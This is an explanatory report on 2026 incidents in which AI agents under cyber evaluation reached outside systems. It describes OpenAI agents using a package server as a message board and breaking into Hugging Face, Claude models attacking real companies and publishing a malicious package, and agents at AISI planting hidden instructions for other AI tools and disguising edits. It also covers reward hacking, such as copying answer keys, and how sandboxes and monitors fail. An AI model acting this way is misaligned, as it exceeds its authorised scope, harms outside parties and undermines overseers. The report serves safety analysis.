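A sandbox may not match the operator's network diagram, because its internet access depends on settings that different people may have written in different places. In Hawk's ordinary setting, a task author who gives one machine in a sandbox internet access gives it to almost all of them. The software beneath the sandbox also matters, since a settings file that doesn't mention the network leaves a task offline in Hawk but online under Docker Compose's defaults. METR tells users of other sandbox systems to verify their isolation before relying on it.

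Siddik proposes that operators list the agent's tools, credentials and routes out of the sandbox, and then test those routes before the run. A useful test runs inside the sandbox, with the same software and privileges as the agent. It should cover attempts to connect directly to the internet, make an external DNS lookup, reach an unapproved site, upload to an approved site, reach the cloud provider's internal addresses and reach another run's sandbox. If the sandbox is locked down, all of these attempts should fail. The test should also include one permitted download that succeeds, because a broken test program could fail at everything and make the sandbox look secure.

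Tests run from inside the sandbox can give misleading results. In one Hawk configuration, the proxy accepts each connection before reaching the destination, so a scan from inside the sandbox shows every port as open. It is safer to check whether any traffic reached an outside server that the operator set up for the test.

Watching a few trial runs is a poor substitute for testing the connection directly. In Irregular's incidents, a direct test would have found the open route to the internet in seconds. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* says that the incidents occurred in fewer than 1 in 10,000 advanced simulations, and usually only after hundreds of steps. At that rate, an operator who watched 100 complete runs would have at most about a 1% chance of seeing one.

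A successful test also goes out of date. Irregular had checked that the name of its fictional company didn't belong to a real one, but missed a little-known website that used it. Because people constantly register new names, Irregular now wants to recheck evaluations before every run. It typically has 48 to 72 hours to complete thousands of simulations, so much of this checking has to be automatic. Hawk's strict setting is a partial model, since it stops an evaluation from starting if it can't apply one of its controls. Raftari would go further and keep verifying the boundary while the agent is working. This makes sense because the agent may change the environment after the test.

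### Telling an agent that it is offline

Telling a model that it has no internet access doesn't remove a network route, block a DNS lookup or revoke a password. In Anthropic's incidents, the instructions described an offline simulation, but the environment was connected to the internet. The false statement may have made matters worse, because it gave the models a reason to think real companies' systems were part of the exercise.

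An agent may also work out where it is. AISI put an open-source agent, OpenClaw, in a sandbox on its research platform and tried to hide details about the setting. According to AISI's *What can sandboxed AI agents learn about their evaluation environments?*, the agent still identified the institute by name, inferred who one of the human operators was and reconstructed a timeline of some of the institute's research. So an operator can't count on an agent believing what its instructions say about the environment.

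An instruction such as "do not contact outside systems" is more useful, because a model that tries to follow instructions can act on it. But it only works if the model cooperates. Raftari argues that a written scope doesn't constrain a program until someone turns it into routes, permissions and rules that a machine enforces. The Australian guidance also warns against relying only on prompts or a model's built-in safeguards.

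### Does a realistic test need the internet?

Real attackers use the internet to look up documentation, download tools and read about newly discovered flaws. Irregular therefore argues that controlled internet access is sometimes critical and that scenarios without it are less realistic. AISI opened the connection in July so that its agents could download tools. Without access, an agent could get a low score that leads a developer to choose safeguards that are too weak, which is also the concern behind switching off filters.

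The argument that offline tests understate an agent's ability is plausible. SandboxEscapeBench gives it some indirect support, because Claude Opus 4.5 did much better on that benchmark when given a hint of the kind a web search might supply. But neither Irregular nor AISI gives a figure for how much ability an offline test misses. Internet access can also inflate a score if the agent finds a published solution. OpenAI's agents, for example, searched outside services for information about the benchmark they were attempting. In July 2026, AISI reported that it had found cheating in all its cyber capability evaluations, though not all cheating requires the internet.

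Some security experts, by contrast, want complete separation. Alspach, in *Frontier AI Testing Needs Stronger Isolation After OpenAI Hugging Face Hack*, reports their view that air-gapped testing may now be essential for the models most capable of cyberattacks. They reason that ordinary network restrictions may no longer be enough, since OpenAI's agents bypassed them. At least one person quoted in the article, an executive at the technology company WWT, has a commercial interest, because WWT's test centre is open to customers for this kind of work. The technical point is still sound, but OpenAI's restrictions depended on a flawed server connected to the internet, so their failure is weaker evidence against a sandbox that has no such server.

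Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the research organisation Apollo Research, takes a position between the two. In Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*, he calls AISI's test "good science and reasonable practice" but says purpose-built monitoring should have been running from the start. Ciaran Martin, the founding head of the NCSC, is blunter: "You just don't test without monitoring." Monitoring makes a live connection less dangerous, but if the monitor only raises an alarm, a message may reach a stranger before anyone responds, whereas a closed route stops the message from leaving.

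Martin also objects to treating the incidents as one kind of failure. The realism argument can't justify the accidental connections at Irregular and Meta, because nobody had weighed realism against risk. AISI's choice was deliberate, so it is a better test of the argument.

AISI has since stopped granting internet access by default and now requires staff to justify it. It had judged the risk acceptable for earlier models and admits that it didn't revisit that judgement quickly enough as models improved. It already used fine-grained network controls in all its other evaluations. After the incident, it paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) lists tighter control of internet access among the changes it made before resuming most of its evaluation work. Open access as a routine setting therefore has little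 support, and the remaining dispute is over whether a dangerous test should have any outside connection at all.

An operator can often put off the decision about internet access by testing offline first. If the model completes the dangerous task there, the developer already knows it needs strong safeguards, and a second test with internet access would add little. The realism argument matters most when a model fails offline and the developer wants to treat the failure as evidence of safety.

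### Supplying the internet without opening it

Much of what an attacker gets from the internet is reading material and software. Only some activities, such as creating accounts, publishing code and writing to people, require the agent to change something outside the test environment. An operator can supply the reading material and software in several ways and simulate the other activities, but each substitute changes what the test measures.

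The simplest substitute for an internet connection is to download tools before the run and install them in the sandbox. The score then depends partly on how well the operator guessed which tools the agent would use, and a skilled agent may score poorly because the tool it would have used is missing. One remedy is to run the task offline, read the log of failed downloads, add what was missing and run it again. Mirroring a whole package index requires less guessing, but the mirror gradually falls out of date. A read-only mirror also can't test whether an agent could publish a malicious package. That requires a mock index inside the sandbox that accepts uploads.

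Operators can give the agent recorded copies of websites, such as documentation and security advisories, instead of live access. Every model sees the same pages, which makes scores easier to compare, and the operator can remove published solutions. But the agent can't open pages that weren't recorded, and search boxes and login forms won't work unless the operator rebuilds them. These gaps may also reveal to the agent that it is in a test, which could change how it behaves.

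An approved list lets the agent reach current pages and software, but it leaves the agent with a live connection. It can also lower a score without anyone noticing. In Hawk, if the operator forgets to approve a site, connections to it fail inside the run, but Hawk itself reports no error. A careless reader of the results could mistake a blocked download for a lack of skill. The list is also hard to write, because a large site may store its files at other addresses. The operator has to approve several addresses, for instance, before an agent can download a model from Hugging Face.

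Large sites are also difficult because the same address may let an agent both read material and contact people. GitHub holds much of the world's open-source code, and its users can propose changes and talk to one another there. An agent limited to reading can study the code but can't contact the people who maintain it. A filter that leaves most of the internet open has to distinguish reading from contacting people on every site. When an operator opens the whole internet in Hawk, most configurations also drop the proxy, which logs requests and limits what the agent can send.

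In AISI's July evaluation, a stocked mirror or a read-only proxy could have supplied many of the tools that the agents needed. With either in place and working, the agent could not have proposed malicious code on GitHub or pressed the maintainer to accept it. AISI would then have missed evidence that a model would do such things, but it has since used simulations to look for that evidence without involving strangers. In September 2026, it reported that GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks, which target software that others rely on, more often in simulations than earlier OpenAI models did.

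## How did OpenAI's test agents reach outside systems in 2026?

The agents that broke into Hugging Face got out through OpenAI's internal package server and then used login credentials that strangers had left exposed online. OpenAI published a timeline of the events in a technical report on August 26, 2026. METR published an outside account the same day, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), produced with Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation.

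In July, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark of 898 tasks. In each task, an agent has to exploit a particular flaw in a program to retrieve a flag. OpenAI meant each agent to work alone.

### From a missing file to an administrator account

The problem began in May, two months before the break-in, when OpenAI was training several research models by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for completing practice tasks. One task depended on a protein database file that the agent couldn't reach. On May 12, the agent left a note on the package server asking any other agent that had the file to upload it. Other agents found notes like this one and added their own, using the server as a message board. They didn't need a flaw to do this, because the shared login OpenAI had given them for downloading packages also let them write files.

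By May 26, agents had gained internet access by exploiting a request-forgery flaw, which let them make a server send requests on their behalf. The same day, agents in an unrelated workload used a separate web-access service and other people's exposed credentials to create a repository on Hugging Face. OpenAI has found no link between that episode and the July break-in. Around this time, an internal OpenAI team noticed cases of forbidden internet access and an agent using the message board.

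On June 26, agents attempting ExploitGym exploited a previously unknown flaw in the package server's login system and made themselves administrators. The next day, a monitoring tool raised an alert because something was scanning the internal network. The responders traced the activity to ExploitGym and saw that agents were using the server to leave messages for each other and to get into the network. The on-call staff advised that the run didn't need to stop.

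The agents kept using the server so heavily that it went down on July 4. When responders investigated on July 5, they found an unauthorised administrator account and took the server offline. They removed the shared login, blocked the flaw in the login system and limited the requests that agents could send. A rebuilt server came online on July 6, without the old messages, and cyber evaluations resumed on July 7. (OpenAI's shorter post about the incident lists the rebuild under July 8.)

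### The break-in

Agents reached the internet again at 00:06 UTC on July 8, less than two days after the rebuilt server came online. By that evening they had a new message board. Within three hours of its first message, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages there, according to METR. By July 13, about 1,200 agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files.

On July 9, two agents separately took control of the virtual machines around their sandboxes. One then tried to connect to the internet, but OpenAI's network controls blocked it. The agent still got out by exploiting the package server, which the controls allowed it to reach.

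An agent found 14 working Hugging Face credentials in a public dataset on July 10 and posted them to the message board. The next morning, the same agent uploaded a dataset that exploited a previously unknown flaw and made a Hugging Face server disclose its secrets. That afternoon, another agent used a second unknown flaw to run commands on one of the company's servers. Less than 13 hours later, agents had administrator-level access to several clusters (groups of servers managed together).

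By July 13, agents had run code on 41 of Hugging Face's data-processing servers and downloaded four private code repositories. They had also taken credentials for the company's private network, cloud accounts and messaging system. Hugging Face cut off their access that day, but most of the agents were no longer active. A large share of them, including all the main coordinators, had stopped running at the same moment early on July 12, and METR doesn't know why.

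METR estimates that about 700 agents took part in the attack. Roughly 95% ran on a research model that OpenAI never intended to release, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which the public could already use. The agents also broke into a test application that a customer of the cloud company Modal had put online, and used it as a base for the attack. Modal's own platform was unharmed.

Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on July 16 without knowing who was responsible. Hugging Face had already reported the attack to law enforcement, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the day after the disclosure, but only as a customer asking whether its data was safe.

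OpenAI discovered its role in the Hugging Face incident because its agents had also attacked OpenAI's own systems. On July 19, a security tool flagged unusual use of the package server's credentials. While investigating, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored on an outside service. Hugging Face had already found the same storage account and the name of OpenAI's package server in its own investigation. OpenAI connected the two incidents on July 20 and disclosed its role on July 21.

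### What the agents were looking for

Many of the agents had already found a way to produce their flags without solving the task, but they had read the ExploitGym paper and expected the scorer to reject any flag they hadn't obtained through the intended flaw. METR concludes that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to find clues about how the scorer worked, while OpenAI's technical report puts more weight on a search for solutions. Either way, the attack was useless to them, because OpenAI's version of the benchmark never checked whether a flag had been obtained through the intended flaw.

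Many of the agents noted in their written reasoning that the attack was out of scope. One wrote, "We're attacking third-party HF using leaked token, potentially outside intended scope." Some refused to take part. Others expressed doubts but went ahead after another agent on the message board gave them permission, which it had no authority to give.

METR's account is the better evidence of how the agents behaved, since its investigators read the agents' raw reasoning. But they had only six days at OpenAI to review about 1,300 records, and they left much of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack. They saw no sign that the model lied to them but can't rule it out. OpenAI also set the scope of the investigation, which excluded the earlier training runs and the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards. The public depends largely on OpenAI's own account of why its precautions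 failed, although the company hired the security firm CrowdStrike to help validate its key findings.

### Why the precautions failed

In early July, OpenAI fixed the flaw that had made the agents administrators, but the rebuilt package server still had an internet connection and accepted requests from agents, so they needed only one more flaw to reach outside systems. OpenAI didn't remove the server from the environment until after July 20. On July 19, agents used the known Linux kernel flaw that OpenAI had left unpatched against OpenAI's own cluster, but that flaw played no part in the Hugging Face break-in.

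The misuse classifiers were off, as is usual in such tests. METR thinks they would probably have blocked many of the agents' actions, but didn't test this. The agents also lacked two protections that OpenAI uses in its public coding product: standing instructions to stay within bounds and avoid harm, and auto-review, in which a second model checks risky actions before they take effect. Including the instructions, like monitoring the agents, would not necessarily have affected the measurement, because the task's target was inside the test environment.

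OpenAI also had chain-of-thought monitoring, which automatically reads the reasoning a model writes out as it works. According to OpenAI, this monitoring already covered many of its advanced training runs and most internal use of coding agents, but not these evaluations. As a result, no monitor was running when the agent described its own attack as possibly out of scope.

Some employees saw warning signs, but the information didn't reach the people who needed it. One team noticed the internet access in May, and a different team handled the outage in July. OpenAI says the leaders responsible for the July response didn't know about the message board or understand why the agents' messages mattered. The June 27 responders had also seen the message board, but nobody stopped the run. OpenAI accepts that some of these signs should have led to an earlier response.

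The benchmark gave agents a reason to look for a way around it. None of OpenAI's models had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, or 22%, but these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to be discussed as one that some model had solved. Difficulty may not explain all of the gap, because agents on hard tasks also worked for longer and so had more time to find the message board. OpenAI found that agents that reasoned more were more likely to join it.

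ExploitGym estimates that 30% to 40% of its targets can't be exploited through the intended flaw, though a task that no model has solved may still be possible. That estimate is higher than the share of tasks OpenAI's models had never solved, perhaps because the scorer accepted a correct flag however the agent had obtained it. The agents also had no good way to stop. OpenAI hadn't consistently rewarded models for reporting that a task was broken, but it now wants to.

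Training had made this worse. The research model behind most of the attack had trained during the weeks when agents could use the first message board and the open connection. OpenAI found that, during one of the model's training runs, agents increasingly probed the systems around them and shared data without permission, and the scoring sometimes rewarded them for it. In one case, an agent broke into where a hidden program was stored, copied the program into its answer and received a high score. If OpenAI had acted on what its team saw in May, it might have closed the connection and prevented some of this learning.

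### What OpenAI's later tests can show

OpenAI has since tested safeguards that it didn't have in place in July. It says its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. It also built a test of how often models attack systems outside their task while attempting ExploitGym. Using the standing instructions and agent software from its public products could reduce that rate more than 100-fold. Auto-review would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run OpenAI checked.

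The monitoring result benefits from hindsight. OpenAI improved its monitors to catch the kinds of behaviour its investigation had found, then tested them on the same incident. A monitor built before July might have missed the early signs, or raised so many false alarms that nobody took the real one seriously. OpenAI gives no false-alarm rate with its claim. An alarm also helps only if someone acts on it, and on June 27 the responders identified the right evaluation but let it continue.

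The 100-fold figure comes from experiments that OpenAI calls preliminary and METR didn't check. Even if the figure is right, a hundredth of 700 agents is seven, and a single agent found both the credentials and the first way into Hugging Face's servers. The attack might still have failed because fewer agents would have had less to share, but the figure alone isn't enough to tell.

These tests are better evidence that useful precautions existed than that those precautions would have worked. In July, OpenAI was using chain-of-thought monitors elsewhere, and it had standing instructions for its public products. Even without hindsight, it is clear that OpenAI could have used both in a test of hacking ability.

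### What could OpenAI have foreseen on July 8?

OpenAI arguably couldn't have predicted the attack. The agents used flaws that neither OpenAI nor the makers of the software knew about. OpenAI had tested the sandbox beforehand, and after the July outage it closed the route to administrator access that it had found. Three attempts to reach outside addresses through the rebuilt server failed on July 6. No one had seen hundreds of agents organise an attack like this before, and OpenAI describes it as the first known case of a group of agents attacking without authorisation. One of the outside investigators, who presumably knew the field's earlier incidents well, wrote a post called *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*.

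An OpenAI team had already seen the agents use the same basic method in May, when they reached the internet through the same kind of package server. In June, the agents had taken over that server. METR had also already published *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a list of cases in which agents had overstepped their tasks or deceived people. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes from the technical report that OpenAI missed several warnings and failed to act on them.

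The disagreement is partly about how precisely someone has to foresee an event. Nobody could have named Hugging Face's unknown flaws or predicted that 700 agents would exploit them together. But it took much less foresight to expect that agents with their filters off would try again to reach the internet through the package server. By July 5, the responders had found for themselves that agents under test had taken control of the server connecting the test environment to the outside world, so they didn't need to know what had happened in May to expect another attempt.

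Knowing this, OpenAI should have been cautious when the tests resumed. It could have stocked the server with packages in advance and cut its internet connection, or had someone watch its outgoing traffic for the first few days. It could also have left out the 198 unsolved tasks until it had checked them. It was foreseeable on July 8 that the agents might get out, and the surprise was mostly how far they would go afterward.

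### The other cases

The Hugging Face incident was the most serious in a long series. According to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), an OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, in June, and the government didn't hear about it until September. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

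In September, OpenAI began publishing cases of AI misbehaviour under a voluntary disclosure framework. By mid-October it had published 19 (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*). Most happened in May or June, and OpenAI discovered many of them only months later. The cases are therefore weak evidence of what OpenAI knew on July 8, but they suggest that the behaviour was common by then.

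In one June case, an agent bypassed the access controls of a government website and downloaded 24 years of hospital bed data. The agent repeatedly questioned in its reasoning whether this was ethical. The automatic grader marked some of the resulting answers correct, so the agent may have earned a reward for breaking in. In another case, on June 26, an agent found access to a stranger's cryptocurrency wallet and spent money from it to complete a task, reasoning that the funds were "effectively abandoned". OpenAI found out about this in September.

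Only some of the 19 cases involved outside systems. *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue* (Forlini, 2026) describes the first six, including one in which a model invented earnings figures and another in which a model left itself notes about hiding mistakes. But in one of the six, which closely resembled the Hugging Face incident on a small scale, agents told to use only local files uploaded them to public websites so that other agents could read them.

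The list is also an incomplete record of incidents that affected outsiders, because OpenAI decides what to include. From mid-May, agents used a German-language coding wiki as a message board and reportedly made more than 15,000 edits. Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident* says that OpenAI had not disclosed the case because it seemed similar to those it had already shared. The Nightingale collective, a group of independent researchers, made it public. Soon afterwards, Fortune (2026) reported that independent researchers had found traces of agents that seemed to be OpenAI's on more websites.

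## What went wrong in tests run by outside evaluators?

OpenAI's agents had to exploit unknown software flaws to get from the company's test environment to Hugging Face. In the tests that outside evaluators ran in 2026, agents already had a connection to the outside world, so they did not need to exploit such flaws, and none escaped a sandbox. The connection was open by mistake at Irregular, while AISI had opened it on purpose.

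### The Claude incidents at Irregular

Anthropic began reviewing its past cyber evaluations on July 23, two days after OpenAI disclosed its role in the Hugging Face break-in. It found signs of internet access the same day and stopped all its cyber evaluations. By the next day, Anthropic had identified three incidents among 141,006 runs. The incidents involved six runs, all in environments that Irregular had built.

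In the most serious incident, Irregular had given a fictional company a name that matched a real website's. Claude Opus 4.7 was supposed to break into the fictional company's chat application and find a particular user's name. In the run that Anthropic later studied most closely, the model attacked the intended target for about 1,800 actions without success. It then searched more widely, found the real company and broke in. It downloaded users' email addresses, read chat histories and deleted an account. The model attacked this company in four runs. It recognised in all four that the company was real, but never stopped for that reason.

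Claude Mythos 5 carried out the attack that used a malicious software package. It had found a document telling a fictional company's developers to install a package that didn't exist on PyPI, and it set out to publish one under that name. Registering with PyPI required an email address. The model spent hundreds of actions looking for a phone number to sign up for one, and for money to pay for the number, before it found an email provider that didn't require a phone number. The package was public for about an hour before PyPI's security systems removed it, and 15 real systems ran it. Anthropic believes that all 15 belonged to security companies that install new packages to check them for malware. One of these systems leaked credentials, which the model used to get into that security company's live database.

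In the remaining incident from July, an internal research model couldn't reach its fictional target. It then scanned about 9,000 other systems on the internet and broke into one company's application using basic techniques. It stopped after working out that the application had nothing to do with the exercise.

In September, Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident, from January, which it had missed in its first search. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had accidentally given its target the same network address as another machine, which made the target unreachable and the task impossible. The model recognised this and tried to abort, but a fault in Anthropic's harness kept the command from working. It tried to give up seven more times. Between these attempts, it looked for other ways to finish the task, reached a stranger's computer, gained administrator access and read one person's private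 information. The run ended only when the model had used up its token budget.

Irregular built the environment in that case, but the broken abort command was Anthropic's. A working command might have ended the run before anything left the test. Anthropic then widened its search to about 481 million transcripts, including many from training and from tests unrelated to hacking, and found no other case as severe.

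### Three more developers

Irregular told OpenAI on July 29 that OpenAI's models had also reached the internet. According to OpenAI, a model attacked a real website whose name matched the fictional target's, exploited a basic weakness, and found and used credentials for the site.

In early August, Meta confirmed a similar case to Fortune (2026) and others, in which its Muse Spark model had exploited a vulnerability at another company. *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (Willison, 2026) quotes a news report in which a Meta spokesperson blamed "a misconfiguration by Irregular". US senator Blunt Rochester (2026) was not satisfied with that explanation and wrote to Meta's chief executive on August 7, questioning Meta's own sandboxing, its detection of unusual activity, and how it authorises tests with reduced safeguards. She evidently expected Meta to answer for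 a test that its contractor had run.

On September 18, Google confirmed that Gemini models had broken into the systems of three companies in May during a test run by Irregular. Sabin (2026), in *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap*, reports that a model guessed passwords in one case and used credentials from a public repository in the other two. It stopped each time once it identified the company as real. Kerns (2026), in *Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry*, reports that Gemini took no information from the companies.

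Irregular says these cases were all the same issue, although they looked like separate failures because the public heard about them one developer at a time, over seven weeks. Constantin (2026), in *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart*, argues that one badly configured test environment is a problem of managing a supplier, not the evidence about what models can do that four separate losses of control would have been. Constantin is right about precautions, because an open connection at one supplier exposed strangers to the models of four developers at once. It also means that none of the four had independently checked the connection well enough to notice.

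### A misunderstanding or a misconfiguration?

Anthropic explains the open connection in two ways. It refers to "a misunderstanding between us and our evaluation partner", which suggests that the two companies had different ideas of how the test should run. But it also describes a misconfiguration that neither company knew about, which suggests that both thought the connection was closed. OpenAI and Meta mention only a misconfiguration.

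Irregular says that internet access was "unintentionally made available", but in the same account it defends controlled internet access and promises a clearer process for agreeing on each test's setup with customers "to prevent future misunderstandings". A source told Sabin that the tests typically had internet access, and that the developers and Irregular didn't fully agree on procedures and safeguards, which left it unclear how each side expected the tests to run.

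If that source is right, the connection may have been normal for this kind of test, and the mistake was Anthropic telling the model in its prompt that it was offline. This is one anonymous person's account, and it conflicts with Irregular's statement that the access was unintentional. But it would explain why Anthropic used the word "misunderstanding" and why nobody noticed the connection for months.

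If the cause was a setup error inside Irregular's environment, the failure is mainly Irregular's. If the companies never settled whether the test would have internet access, they share the failure, and Anthropic's share is larger because it wrote the prompt.

The two companies also describe the extent of the problem differently. Irregular says the issue came from "a single evaluation scenario", the one with the real company's name. That fits the OpenAI and Google cases, but Anthropic's three July incidents each involved a different scenario, and the January case came from another challenge in the same environment. Renaming the fictional company would have prevented only the first of Anthropic's four incidents, all of which involved the open connection.

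Irregular points out that its instructions gave the model the target's addresses inside the test network, and that models attacked the real website without being told to. Anthropic says its prompt set no limits on where the model could look for the flag. Both statements can be true, because an agent can be told where its target is without being told that everything else is off limits.

Irregular puts the incident rate at fewer than 1 in 10,000 simulations, but it runs at least thousands of simulations to assess a model before release. If the rate were exactly 1 in 10,000 and the runs were independent, 5,000 runs would have about a 39% chance of producing at least one incident. An operator running that many simulations has to plan for incidents.

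### Did the models think it was a simulation?

In July, Anthropic said Claude had attacked real companies because it believed they were part of the exercise. By September, the company had withdrawn much of this explanation. It now says it shouldn't have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based only on what Claude wrote. It attributes the incidents partly to the models' recklessness and partly to their biased reasoning, which means reading evidence in whatever way justifies carrying on.

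The evidence is strongest for Mythos 5. Anthropic showed fresh copies of the model the outputs it had received during its run, one at a time and without context. The copies judged that 79% of the outputs probably came from real systems. During the run, the model had clearly identified its surroundings as real in about 1% of its actions. It could recognise signs that the systems were real, but it usually explained them away.

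Anthropic also replayed parts of the runs with small changes. Opus 4.7 engaged with the real company's website in about 69% of unaltered replays. Adding a registration record that showed a long-established business made almost no difference, presumably because the model had already identified the company as real. A notice on the website that access was not permitted cut the rate to about 23%, and most of the remaining engagement was harmless browsing. A note from the operator prohibiting access cut the rate to zero. Explicit prohibitions changed this model's behavior, but none of the original prompts had said which systems were in scope.

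A sentence about scope is therefore a very cheap precaution, but it may not last through a long run. When Anthropic reminded Mythos 5 of the scope immediately before a harmful action, the model stopped in 90% of replays. When the reminder came three turns earlier, it stopped in only 40%. The runs in these incidents lasted from about 10 to 34 hours, so an instruction given once at the start might have little force by the end. (These are replays, in which another model simulated some of the environment's responses and graded the results, so the exact rates are less reliable than the differences between them.)

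The replays also weaken the most hopeful finding from July, that the newest of the three models had stopped by itself. When Anthropic restarted the research model at the point where it had originally backed away, it backed away again only about 5.5% of the time, which suggests its restraint was mostly luck. Google hasn't published a comparable test of Gemini, so it's hard to tell whether Gemini's better conduct was any more dependable.

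None of this excuses the open connection, and Anthropic still believes the incidents wouldn't have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended. But Opus 4.7 knew its target was a real company, so it doesn't fit Constantin's defence of the models, which is that a model attacking what it takes to be an exercise is doing what it was asked to do.

### An open connection at the UK institute

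AISI's incident began on July 25 with a routine comparison of an existing cyber range and a new one. AISI ran seven models on the two ranges, for a total of 122 runs. On July 28 its security staff noticed data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. They stopped the runs and isolated the machines within about an hour.

AISI found 19 out-of-scope actions in 10 of the 122 runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in 9 of its 43 runs (21%), and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs (3%). The other five models took none in their combined 44 runs.

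These rates are less precise than they look because the runs affected one another. An agent left public messages on GitHub, offering to work with other agents on the same challenge and explaining how to reuse its accounts. Later agents found and used them. GPT-5.6 Sol reused an access token that another developer's agent had left in public. Most of the 19 actions were part of one sustained effort by Mythos 5 to get malicious code into an open-source project. When someone publicly challenged its proposal, the agent edited its earlier posts to look harmless and considered returning under a new identity. It also sent files to real people and planted hidden instructions meant for other people's AI coding tools.

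The agents used a connection that AISI had given them and never tried to break out of their virtual machines, so stronger virtual machines would have made no difference. The prompt named the networks they were allowed to attack and several systems that were out of bounds, but it didn't explain what they could and couldn't do on the open internet. AISI says it had not previously been clear that models with alignment training needed such instructions.

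In some runs, a mistake in AISI's prompt also led the agent to believe it couldn't solve the task without going out of scope. AISI thinks nearly impossible tasks push models towards more "creative" and transgressive methods. But this explains only part of what happened, since agents also went out of scope when they had everything they needed to solve the task as intended.

AISI has found no real-world harm, though it acknowledges that harm was sometimes narrowly avoided. A human reviewer rejected the malicious code, and a member of the public who was suspicious of it opened it only in a secure, isolated environment. AISI had arranged neither of these protections, so they can hardly count as its own precautions.

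### Kimi K3 and the answer key

A much milder case involved Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Frontier Security, an American testing firm independent of Moonshot, was measuring the model's defensive skills. The model didn't hack anyone, but instead of solving its task, it copied the benchmark's answer key from GitHub and read the solution (The Next Web, 2026).

Frontier clarified on August 8 that most of the web had been blocked, according to ComplexDiscovery, though early reports had described an escape to the open internet. The model could still reach GitHub through a list of approved sites meant to let the sandbox maintain its software packages. A read-only rule wouldn't have helped, because the model only needed to read the answers. The operator had to keep them off every site on the list.

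Ticong (2026), in *Kimi K3 Reached GitHub During Cybersecurity Test, Exposing Sandbox Gap*, describes a dispute over whether the model or the test environment was to blame. Frontier's chief executive, Yaron Singer, says the model lacked guardrails that would have stopped it. Frontier has an interest in blaming the model because it sells evaluations and set up this one. The model did cheat, but it reached GitHub by a route that Frontier had approved.

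### The pattern across 22 incidents

*A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents* (Bouke, 2026) audits 22 public reports of agents that acted, or tried to act, beyond what their operators had approved. The reports date from January 2025 to September 2026 and include accounts of the Hugging Face attack, most of the Irregular cases, AISI's incident and Kimi K3.

In 19 of the 22 cases, the agent had an open route out of an environment that was meant to be isolated. (Bouke counts AISI's case among them, although AISI had opened that connection deliberately.) In 13, the report states that the agent carried on rather than stopping or asking for help. Five reports don't mention stopping. In six cases, the agent couldn't have completed its task within the approved scope, and in nine more the report doesn't make clear whether it could have.

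Organisations mostly write reports after something has got out, so reports about open connections are bound to be common. The 19 incidents therefore don't show that an open connection usually leads to an incident. They also aren't independent, since six of them come from Irregular's environment.

The count of impossible tasks is the least certain. A second reader of the same reports agreed with the first on whether the task was possible in only 55% of cases, mostly because one inferred an answer where the other recorded "unknown". For example, Bouke classes Mythos 5's task as impossible within scope, while Anthropic says it is unsure whether the package attack was the intended solution.

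Bouke also offers a formula for separating the agent's contribution from the environment's:

*e* = *a* × *b*

Here *e* is the chance that a given attempt has an effect outside the approved scope, *a* is the chance that the agent tries something out of scope, and *b* is the chance that the environment lets it succeed. An attempt can be either one step or one try at the task, as long as the unit stays the same throughout.

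In one study in Bouke's review, an agent tried a prohibited action in 23 of 25 runs and succeeded in 3. If each run counts as one attempt, *a* is 23/25, or 0.92, and *b* is 3/23, or about 0.13. Their product, *e*, is 0.12, which matches the 3 successes in 25 runs. The agent tried the action in nearly every run and the environment usually stopped it, but a reader who knew only the 12% might think the agent was fairly well behaved. If the environment had blocked nothing, *b* would have been 1 and *e* would have been 92%.

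Halving *a* reduces *e* as much as halving *b* does, but different people usually have to make the two reductions. The developer controls most of the training and instructions, which mostly affect *a*. Whoever runs the environment largely controls the network rules and credential handling, which mostly affect *b*. Bouke cautions that the division isn't clean, because what an agent tries depends partly on what the environment offers and what it has already blocked.

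An agent usually gets many attempts, so the outcome also depends on whether it can stop. Suppose an agent faces an impossible task, and on each attempt it has a 1% chance of causing an out-of-scope effect and a 3% chance of giving up. If those chances stay the same and there is no limit on attempts, it has a 1 in 4 chance of causing an out-of-scope effect before it gives up. If the harness ignores its requests to stop, as Anthropic's did in January, the chance approaches 100%. Bouke cites a benchmark in which GPT-5's rate of cheating fell from 54% to 9% when researchers let it flag a task for human help.

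The published reports don't include enough information to calculate *a* or *b* for the real incidents. A report written after a breach describes the attempt that got through but not how many the environment blocked first. Readers therefore can't tell whether an agent tried once and met no resistance or tried a thousand times against a boundary that nearly always held. In the first case the operator should start by fixing the network, while in the second the developer has at least as much to fix as the operator.

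## How are evaluations watched, and who can stop them?

An operator can count an agent's attempts to leave a test only if something recorded them. To interrupt the agent, a person or a program also has to read the record while the test is running. The main things to watch are network traffic, the agent's tool calls, system logs and the model's written reasoning.

### What each record can miss

Network records show which addresses a sandbox contacted, when, and how much data it sent. An agent can't easily alter them if the operator collects them outside the sandbox. Security staff at AISI caught the agents through these records when they saw data leaving through Tor, but this took some luck. AISI says the agent was using Tor to get around some of GitHub's network restrictions. If it had sent the same malicious code over an ordinary connection, the traffic might have looked like any other visit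 to a popular site.

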